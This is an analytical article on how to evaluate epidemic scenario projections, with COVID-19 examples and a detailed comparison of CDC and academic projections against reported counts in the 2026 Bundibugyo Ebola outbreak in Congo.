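Replacing the round quickly was good practice, but it complicates the agency's record. Seven of the 11 Swedish rounds included a matching scenario, or 7 of 10 if the replaced round does not count. Darabi and colleagues counted it. The US researchers left out Round 10, which the hub never released, and scored Round 5 only on the short period before Delta took over, when it beat the four-week forecasts for some outcomes. Leaving out the later weeks makes sense for judging the models, because the round's assumptions no longer held, but it hides how soon a planner relying on Round 5 would have needed a new round.

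The Swedish success rate also depends on whether one matching scenario is enough for a round to count as a success. Counted individually, 9 of 27 scenarios matched (33%), while 7 of 11 rounds had at least one match (64%). If nine matches were scattered at random among the scenarios, about seven rounds would contain at least one, so the higher rate is not evidence of extra skill. The lower rate is not necessarily poor, because the scenarios in a round should differ and at most one can come true.

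When a scenario range has no stated probability, the scorer has to assume one to calculate an interval score. Suppose the lowest scenario gives 200 cases a week, the highest gives 1,600, and 2,000 occur. If the scorer treats the range as a 50% interval, the score is 1,400 for the width plus 4 × 400 for the miss, or 3,000. As a 95% interval, the same range scores 1,400 + 40 × 400, or 17,400. Checking only whether the outcome fell inside the range avoids this choice but favors the widest range.

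Press reports often use the highest number to represent a whole set of projections, as they did with CDC's 1.4 million Ebola cases. On 31 October 2020, as the government announced a second lockdown for England, British officials showed several models' projections of daily COVID-19 deaths. Criticism focused on one projection of 4,000 deaths a day, which assumed no further action, according to *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of 'reasonable worst-case scenario' coronavirus* (Osborne, 2020). Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, read the models' values for 1 November off the published curves. The model behind the 4,000 figure, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, projected about 1,000 deaths that day. The others projected 486, 266 and 234, and the actual number was just over 200.

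The lockdown began on 5 November, so it cannot explain that gap. The opening weeks of a scenario can often be scored like a forecast, before its assumptions have had time to fail, but the peak of 4,000 cannot.

The 4,000 figure was also out of date, because the modellers had already replaced that projection with a lower one, according to the BBC's *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* (2020). Days after the briefing, the government corrected the range on another slide. AOL's *Government criticised after errors emerge in key Covid-19 projections* (2020) reported that the top of the range for 8 December fell from more than 1,400 deaths a day to about 1,000, while the central projection stayed just under 800. A toll of 1,200 deaths that day would have fallen within the original range but above the corrected one.

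### Projections that change behaviour

Forecasters have long worried that publishing a forecast can make it wrong. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this ruled out valid economic forecasts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. Suppose people respond to a published forecast of x deaths by taking enough care that 1,000 − x/2 deaths occur. A forecast of 1,000 would be followed by 500 deaths, but a forecast of 667 would be followed by about 667.

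That solution requires forecasters to know how people will respond, and it sometimes doesn't exist. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of a surge is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the surge, which otherwise always comes. Any single forecast is then wrong. A conditional forecast, which states what happens with and without distancing, is right in both cases.

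This is the best theoretical argument for scenarios, but it holds only if the forecast influences the epidemic solely through the stated condition. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) studies the Imperial College London projections of March 2020. Britain's scientific advisers discussed the projections on 16 March and two days later recommended closing schools immediately. The projections may also have changed individual behaviour directly, although the evidence for this is weaker. If so, publishing them affected how strictly people kept their distance, which is one of the model's inputs, and therefore changed the "with distancing" scenario itself.

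Conditional forecasts also give modellers an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose epidemics are easy to predict under lockdown and hard to predict without one. A modeller would score better by exaggerating how bad the epidemic would be without a lockdown. If this persuades the government to impose one, the easy projection scores well and nobody can test the exaggerated one. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts when a forecast cannot affect the outcome, generally fail to do so when it can.

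van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that the Imperial projections were not refuted when policy steered Britain away from them, and that changing the course of an epidemic is a second way for a model to succeed. The trouble with rewarding influence is that a more frightening number may have more of it. Lucie White, one of the paper's writers, argues in the LSE COVID-19 blog's *how models change the world and what we should do about it* (2021) that people might judge models partly by their effects afterwards, but that modellers should not design them with those effects in mind. Modellers who expect such judgement may find it hard to ignore.

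### Remedies and objections

Modellers can publish every projection with its date, data and assumptions. After the October 2020 briefing, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* called on governments to publish a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions whenever they refer to it publicly. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19* (2020) that his advisory group published its papers every week. He added that there were sometimes delays because the government office he ran did not own the data. The US hub kept its scenario definitions and the teams' submissions in a public online repository.

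An archive of past projections makes the other remedies possible, but it does not settle which version should be judged. It also gives critics more old worst cases to quote. That drawback seems acceptable, because without the old versions nobody can check a claim that the modellers had already corrected a projection.

If modellers assign probabilities to a complete set of scenarios, anyone can score the set as a forecast. Modellers can do this for how easily a variant spreads, but assigning a probability to a policy means predicting a government's decision, which may depend on the projection. Runge and colleagues point out that the same factor can be a decision for one reader and an uncertainty for another. CDC chooses its vaccination advice, for example, but a hospital has to plan without knowing what that advice will be. Modellers could compromise by giving probabilities only for the variant.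 Readers would then get a separate forecast for each policy, and scorers could test the forecast for the policy the government chose.

Scoring every version of a projection at every horizon stops modellers and critics from picking the version that suits them. But one unexpected event can make several successive versions wrong. The spread of Delta made four consecutive rounds from the US hub out of date, and counting those as four independent failures would exaggerate the evidence against the hub. Scorers also need to report each horizon separately. Otherwise a team that revises every week will look better than one that revises every two months, because more of its projections are short-range.

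Scores for weeks after a scenario's assumption has failed reflect both the departure from the scenario and the model's own error. In the US evaluation, removing those weeks left the score the same or better in 64 of 84 comparisons. Publishing both scores would serve planners, who care about the full period, and modellers, who learn more from the shortened one.

Modellers can re-run a model as it stood on the original date, using the conditions that actually occurred. Howerton and Lessler do this for many places, fit a curve showing how the error varies with the condition, and read off the error at the original scenarios. Their alternative uses differences among places to estimate what would have happened under each scenario, without re-running the models. In their simulations, re-running recovered the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 tests, and the alternative did so in 10. They still prefer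 the alternative in most cases, partly because it does not rely on modellers to ignore what they have since learned. Modellers could reduce the influence of hindsight by publishing, in advance, a simple formula that approximates their model's output for any value of the condition.

Both methods need the condition to vary from place to place, so neither works for a national lockdown. A good result for the conditions that came true is also weak evidence that the model is accurate for the others. In the vaccination example, re-running the model at 60% might give 8,000 admissions, 500 too low, although the same model was 2,000 too low at 50%.

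*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) tested its model by running it from 13 dates between 14 September and 7 December 2020, using the policies that the government actually adopted and withholding later hospital admissions. The four-week projections followed the main turning points of the autumn wave, including the fall around the second national lockdown. At the longest horizon, the model tended to overstate how much the policies would reduce admissions. Withholding the admissions data may not have fully hidden the outcome, since a language model could have learned about that autumn from its training text.

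### What scenarios are for

Most scenarios have a purpose other than prediction. Runge and colleagues consider a set of scenarios well designed if it answers its main question and serves its users, even if none of its assumptions come true. They describe six purposes and classify the US hub's first 17 rounds by purpose.

| Purpose | What the scenarios do | US rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Compare possible actions | 3 |
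| Value of information | Show whether the best action depends on something unknown | 6 |
| Situational awareness | Show what may be coming | 6 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Show which unknowns matter most | 1 |
| Horizon scanning | Explore plausible extremes | 1 |
| Forecasting | Combine into one forecast | 0 |

Round 1 included a scenario with no vaccination, although the vaccine was already approved and in production. Nobody expected that scenario to happen. Its purpose was to let planners see how much difference vaccination would make, so scoring it as a prediction would be pointless.

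For the value-of-information rounds, the ranking of the options matters more than the number of cases. In each of the six rounds, one option ranked best under every assumption the modellers used about the unknown. This is reassuring if the models were right, but Runge and colleagues wonder whether the hub chose the uncertainties that mattered most. Rankings are also hard to check because a government usually tries only one option at a time.

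Runge and colleagues became somewhat more favourable to scoring between drafts. In their 2023 preprint, they wrote that being able to evaluate scenarios "is not a requirement". In the 2024 version, they list the benefits of evaluation, such as better models and more trust from users, and suggest choosing factors that researchers can later measure. Howerton and Lessler add that designers should write the evaluation plan before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust the rules to improve the score. They also accept that designers will sometimes need scenarios that nobody can evaluate. If designers had kept only measurable factors, they would have had to leave out distancing measures and immune escape, which the US researchers could not check but public health agencies needed to plan for.

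## Projections and outcomes in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak

CDC published projections in June 2026 for the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, comparing four levels of patient isolation. The projections ended on 22 August, so they can now be compared with the reported counts. Researchers made a separate projection from counts up to 14 July. It runs until January 2027, but the outbreak has already outgrown all of its scenarios.

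Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind the West African Ebola epidemic, had caused only two recorded outbreaks before this one, in Uganda in 2007 and in Congo in 2012. No approved vaccine or treatment exists for it. Congo's government declared the current outbreak on 15 May 2026. The outbreak is centred in Ituri, a north-eastern province with armed conflict and about a million displaced people.

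### The reported counts

Congo's public health institute publishes the cumulative number of confirmed cases almost daily. The table's figures up to 14 July come from *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*. *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* gives the count for 15 August, and *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness* gives the count for 23 September. WHO published the other counts. The one for 26 August is from *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the one for 17 November is from WHO (2026), and the latest is from the December edition of *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

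| Date | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | New cases per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | 105 | 10 | |
| 13 June | 782 | 181 | 34 |
| 30 June | 1,406 | about 440 | 37 |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | 48 |
| 15 August | 4,945 | 2,325 | 90 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 77 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 75 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 62 |

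Daily cases nearly doubled between early July and early August, then slowly fell by about a third. Some of the summer rise came from record-keeping. Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), a briefing from a group that compiles a public case list, notes an unusually large jump in the institute's report for 22 July. The institute attributed the jump mainly to merging provincial databases, so some of those patients had probably fallen ill weeks earlier. WHO also attributed part of the rise in late August to wider testing and old records, but judged that transmission was still high and the outbreak was expanding.

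### CDC's June projections

Congo had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected Ebola deaths by 24 May, so nobody knew how many people had died. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted their model three times, assuming 50, 100 or 200 deaths by that date.

Each simulated outbreak began with one person catching the virus from an animal, and every infected person infected a random number of others. For each assumed number of deaths, the researchers ran simulations until they had 500 outbreaks that reached that number by 24 May and had a first death by 24 April. They then simulated the 90 days from 24 May to 22 August with 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of people with symptoms isolated. These patients entered isolation an average of two days after falling ill and infected nobody afterwards.

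The researchers assumed a median R0 of 2.51, with half the values between 2.27 and 2.82, taken from published estimates for Ebola. The R0 values in the simulations they kept were almost the same as the assumed ones, because a death total for a single date fits many speeds of spread. A fast outbreak that began in late February can produce 50 deaths by 24 May, and so can a slower one that began in January.

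CDC's supplement, *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak*, gives the timings needed to calculate how isolation affects R. With an average delay of two days before isolation, isolated patients have already caused about 12% of the infections they would have caused without it. The table uses that figure to estimate R and shows the results for 50 assumed deaths.

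| Patients isolated | R after 24 May | Simulations with 20,000 or more cases | Simulations with 4,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | just under 1 | 1% | 3% |

At 70% isolation, 94% of simulations stayed below 10,000 cases and 90% stayed below 2,000 deaths. Assuming more deaths by 24 May made large outbreaks more likely, much as a later start to isolation would. With 100 deaths assumed by that date and 70% isolation, only 73% of simulations stayed below 2,000 deaths. With 200 deaths assumed, 42% of simulations reached 10,000 cases even at 70% isolation.

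### The dispute over R0

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) called CDC's R0 relatively high in its *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread*, published on 17 June 2026. An earlier outbreak of the same virus had an estimated R0 of 1.37 (95% interval 0.85 to 2.02). ECDC concluded that CDC's model might overestimate infections, and noted that the model left out people's own precautions and that the method suits the early weeks of an outbreak better than longer projections.

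Under CDC's timings, about 15 days pass between a person's infection and the infections they cause. At that interval, infections grow about 6% a day with an R0 of 2.51 and about 2% a day with an R0 of 1.37. Over 90 days, they multiply by roughly 250 at the higher R0 and by about six at the lower one.

Evidence from the virus's first known outbreak also points to a lower value. In *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007*, de Padua and Akhmetzhanov (2026) re-analysed that outbreak and estimated that the reproduction number was 1.55 and fell below 1 after control measures began.

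But a low R0 makes it hard to explain how the 2026 outbreak grew so large before anyone noticed it. If a third of infected people die, 50 deaths require at least 150 infections. At 2% growth a day, one infection takes about eight months to become 150, so the virus would have been spreading since the previous autumn. Investigators suspected it had spread undetected for only several weeks. The outbreak could have reached 150 infections sooner if a few people infected many others early on, or if several people caught the virus separately from animals. Mooring and colleagues found no evidence that R0 was unusually large. They attributed the high risk mainly to the outbreak's size when laboratories first confirmed it.

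The June data could not settle the question. ECDC reports an estimate with a 90% interval of 1.29 to 3.06, which contains all three of the values above. The estimate comes from Epiforecasts, a modelling group that includes researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

### What happened by 22 August

Congo had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths on 22 August, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists. If 50 people had died by 24 May, the case count fits CDC's 70% scenario, in which 94% of simulations stayed below 10,000 cases. The death count fits less well, because it is higher than in at least 90% of the scenario's simulations.

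The match on cases is weak evidence that the 70% isolation scenario came true. The "below 10,000" range also includes every simulation at 95% isolation and 15% of those at 20%. In the 70% scenario, R drops to just under 1 on 24 May, so new infections soon level off or slowly fall. But in Congo, confirmed cases rose from 34 a day in early June to 90 a day by late July. Wider testing explains some of that rise, but WHO did not think it explained all of it. The outbreak probably reached the projected range without following the scenario.

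The mismatch on deaths comes mostly from the fatality ratio. CDC's model assumed that about 33% of infected people die, with a 95% range of 19.5% to 48.1%, because 32% and 34% had died in the two earlier outbreaks. Deaths were 48% of confirmed cases on 22 August. If 33% had died, the 5,514 cases would have produced about 1,800 deaths, within the range of most of the 70% simulations.

Either the virus killed a larger share of patients than before, or laboratories missed many people who survived. If the fatality ratio was 33%, the 2,642 deaths imply about 8,000 infections, still below 10,000. The high share of deaths outside treatment centres makes missed survivors plausible, since a death can prompt a test that a mild illness would not. The confirmed counts alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Epiforecasts' estimate of the fatality ratio in June, 28% to 61%, is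 compatible with both.

### Infections that nobody confirmed

Three groups estimated in May and June how many infections the official figures left out.

| Group | Date of estimate | True infections divided by reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial College London | 16 May | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Epistorm | about 16 May | 1.16 (0.4 to 2.7) |
| Epiforecasts | 13 June | 3.0 to 10.2 |

These ratios do not show that reporting got worse, because they use different kinds of case counts. The official figures in mid-May were mostly suspected cases, 336 of them according to Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026). Epiforecasts compared its estimate of 2,321 to 8,011 infections with the 782 confirmed cases.

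If there were still three times as many infections as confirmed cases on 22 August, the total was about 16,500. Only 6% of CDC's simulations with 70% isolation reached 10,000 cases, so the outbreak would look much more like its scenarios with less isolation. A ratio of ten would give about 55,000 infections. Such a high ratio is doubtful for August because confirmed deaths would then be only about 5% of infections, unless health workers had also missed most of the deaths. The ratio probably fell as testing expanded, but ESCMID's specialists noted that many cases still came from outside known chains of transmission. De Padua and Akhmetzhanov estimated that surveillance missed 15% of cases in the much smaller Uganda outbreak of 2007.

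The Epiforecasts range also helps in judging which of CDC's three starting points was right. In CDC's model, 50 deaths by 24 May correspond to roughly 470 infections on that date and 1,600 on 13 June if nobody is isolated. Reaching the Epiforecasts range of 2,321 to 8,011 infections by 13 June would take roughly 70 to 250 deaths by 24 May. The simulations starting from 100 or 200 deaths therefore deserve at least as much attention as the 50-death set, which CDC put in its summary. With 70% isolation, 17% of simulations starting from 100 deaths ended with 2,000 to 3,999 deaths, the band that contains the real count, compared with 7% of those starting from 50.

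### How many patients health workers isolated

Nobody has published a reliable isolation rate for June to August, which is needed to decide which scenario to compare with the outcome. If the rate was at the lower end of the four levels modeled, as a CDC official suggested in June, the model was much too pessimistic, since 85% of the simulations with 20% isolation reached 10,000 cases.

The isolation rate inferred from the case counts depends heavily on R0. Confirmed cases rose from about 37 to 48 a day between mid-June and early July, which implies an R of about 1.3 assuming CDC's timings. They fell slowly between September and late October, which implies an R slightly below 1. The table shows the isolation rate that would produce each R, given CDC's two-day delay, if nothing else reduced transmission.

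| Period | R from confirmed cases | Isolation needed if R0 is 2.51 | Isolation needed if R0 is 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June to early July | 1.3 | 55% | 6% |
| September to late October | 0.96 | 70% | 34% |

According to WHO, 452 of the 720 deaths reported between 28 October and 17 November occurred in communities and 268 in treatment centres. Laboratories confirmed about 1,300 cases in those three weeks, so at least a third of confirmed patients died without being in a treatment centre, and at most two-thirds can have been isolated in one. The share isolated was lower still if some survivors stayed at home or some infections went unconfirmed.

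That is less than the 70% needed to keep cases from growing with an R0 of 2.51. Either something else reduced transmission, such as safe burials or people avoiding the sick, or R0 was lower than CDC assumed. Both possibilities support ECDC's view that the model would overestimate infections, although the autumn records cannot show what happened before 22 August.

Health workers were following up 82% of known contacts on 26 August and between 79% and 84% in the eight weeks before the December update, against a target of 95%. These percentages exclude contacts whom tracers never identified.

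### A six-month projection from July

Few groups projected case totals months ahead. Of the studies that ECDC summarised in June, only CDC's did. By 13 June, Epistorm's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), the web page of a group at Northeastern University, listed four reports on the risk of spread to other places and the outbreak's current size. De Padua and Akhmetzhanov mention an early projection of more than 2,000 cases within three months, a number that Congo passed by mid-July.

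*Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* gives the most detailed later projection. The researchers, most of them at Congolese institutions, posted it on 18 August and published a revised version in a journal on 6 October. Both versions use data up to 14 July. In the August version, the cumulative total grew 7.8% a day in late May and early June, 3.6% a day until the end of June and 2.8% a day in early July, so the doubling time lengthened from 8.9 to 25.1 days. The researchers then projected the total for 14 January 2027.

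| Scenario | Method | August version | October version | When the real count passed the August figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid containment | Logistic curve | 2,624 | 2,435 | Late July |
| Improved control | Gompertz curve, two parameters cut by 30% | 2,701 | Dropped | Late July |
| Continued slowing | Gompertz curve | 3,942 | 3,508 | Early August |
| Resurgence | Gompertz curve, same parameters raised by 30% | 5,139 | Dropped | About 18 August |
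| Constant daily cases | 47.6 a day | 10,839 | 10,839 | Early November |

The outbreak had overtaken four of the five scenarios by about the day the researchers posted them. The October version lowered its projections for two of the remaining three, although Congo had reported 7,890 cases on 23 September. The researchers explain that their dataset ended on 14 July and that later totals can be used to test the projections. The October version is therefore useful as a record of what the July data implied, but not for planning in October.

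The researchers could have seen earlier from the case counts that some of their estimates were too low. In the October version, the fitted logistic and Gompertz curves gave 1,992 and 2,024 cases for 14 July, below the 2,073 reported that day. In the August version, the improved-control scenario gave 1,525 cases for 14 August, fewer than health workers had confirmed a month earlier. Anchoring every scenario to the latest count would have prevented both problems.

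The resurgence scenario was close to the reported count at first, projecting 4,567 cases for 14 August against 4,945 reported a day later. The projection then flattened, adding only about 570 cases over the next five months. In the researchers' version of the Gompertz curve, one of the two parameters they raised sets how quickly growth fades. Raising it made the curve level off sooner, which is an odd way to represent a resurgence caused by insecurity.

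The real case count exceeded both August uncertainty ranges before the researchers posted them. The range for the Gompertz scenario was 3,519 to 4,668 cases. The researchers also fitted a Gompertz curve with a different statistical method, which gave a central estimate of 2,397 and a range of 1,948 to 2,839, so the two ranges did not overlap. The October version omits the second fit on the grounds that it changed no conclusion.

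The researchers limited the shape of their Richards curve to exclude solutions they considered biologically implausible. When they removed the limit, the typical gap between the curve and the counts fell from 34 cases to 19, and the projected final size rose above 24,000. They rightly concluded that the data could not determine the final size, but this means the final sizes of about 2,400 and 3,500 in their other scenarios also had little support.

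The researchers also included no scenario between constant daily cases and exponential growth. They rejected an exponential curve as unrealistic, and the one they fitted would indeed have given about three million cases by January. But no scenario allowed daily cases to keep rising for several weeks before levelling off, which is what happened.

### A test that was always too low

The researchers ran a rolling-origin test of the Gompertz curve, projecting the 14 July total from four earlier dates. The actual total was 2,073.

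| Days before 14 July | Projected total | Error in the total | Shortfall in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1,514 | −27.0% | |
| 17 | 1,620 | −21.9% | 57% |
| 11 | 1,820 | −12.2% | 46% |
| 6 | 1,956 | −5.7% | 42% |

(The last column compares the projected rise from the reported total on each date with the actual rise. The published tables give no total for the earliest date.)

The error in the total shrinks mainly because the forecast horizon gets shorter. Even six days ahead, the curve missed 42% of the new cases. According to the October version, the four tests share one target date and much of the same data, so they do not establish a general pattern. But they agree with what followed, and a forecaster could have used them in July to reject the Gompertz scenario as a central estimate, or at least to raise it.

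### Re-fitting to the reported totals

The projected number of cases depends on the curve used. Suppose a forecaster fits three curves to the cumulative totals on 14 July and again on 26 August, each time projecting to the next date. The exponential curve continues the latest average growth rate, which is 2.8% a day for the first projection and 2.4% for the second. The generalised growth curve passes through the three most recent totals, which are those for 13 June, 30 June and 14 July in the first projection and 30 June, 14 July and 26 August in the second. The third curve is a straight line that continues the latest average number of daily cases, which is 47.6 for the first projection and 86.5 for the second.

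| Curve | From 14 July to 26 August | From 26 August to 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6,800 | 42,000 |
| Generalised growth | 5,000 | 26,000 |
| Constant daily cases | 4,100 | 13,000 |
| Reported | 5,794 | 11,613 |

As of 26 August, generalised growth had done best, with an error of 13%, while the exponential was 17% too high and constant daily cases were 29% too low. Choosing a curve by its latest score would have made the November projection much worse, because the re-fitted generalised growth curve projected 2.3 times the real count, while constant daily cases came within 12% of it.

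The exponential projection was also still too high after re-fitting, even though its growth rate fell. The longer horizon explains only part of the error, because the new projection was already about 80% too high after 43 days, the length of the earlier one. By 17 November, it implied about 1,000 new cases a day, when the actual number was fewer than 70.

The re-fits went wrong because the totals between 14 July and 26 August made growth look steadier than it was. Daily cases had risen sharply, partly because databases were merged, so the estimated p of the generalised growth curve rose from 0.55 to 0.79, closer to exponential growth. There was a possible sign of slowing in mid-August, as cases averaged 77 a day between 15 and 26 August, down from 90 over the previous month. Continuing at 77 a day would have given about 12,200 cases by 17 November, 5% above the actual total. To make that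 projection, the forecaster would have had to use new cases over a short window instead of growth in the total since July, and risk being misled by an ordinary fluctuation.

A set of scenarios made from all three curves would have included the outcome on 26 August but not the one on 17 November, which was below all of them. None of the three allows daily cases to fall. Logistic and Gompertz curves do, but the versions the researchers fitted in July projected only about 2,400 and 3,100 cases for 26 August. A useful set of scenarios in late August would have included rising, level and slowly falling daily cases, all starting from the latest count.

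Over a short horizon, the choice of curve has little effect on the projected total. The same projection made from 17 November, using averages since 26 August, gives 13,200 cases by 2 December with exponential growth and 12,700 with constant daily cases. The reported total was 12,550, so the projections were 5% and 1% too high. For new cases after 17 November, the exponential projection was 66% too high and the constant one 12% too high.
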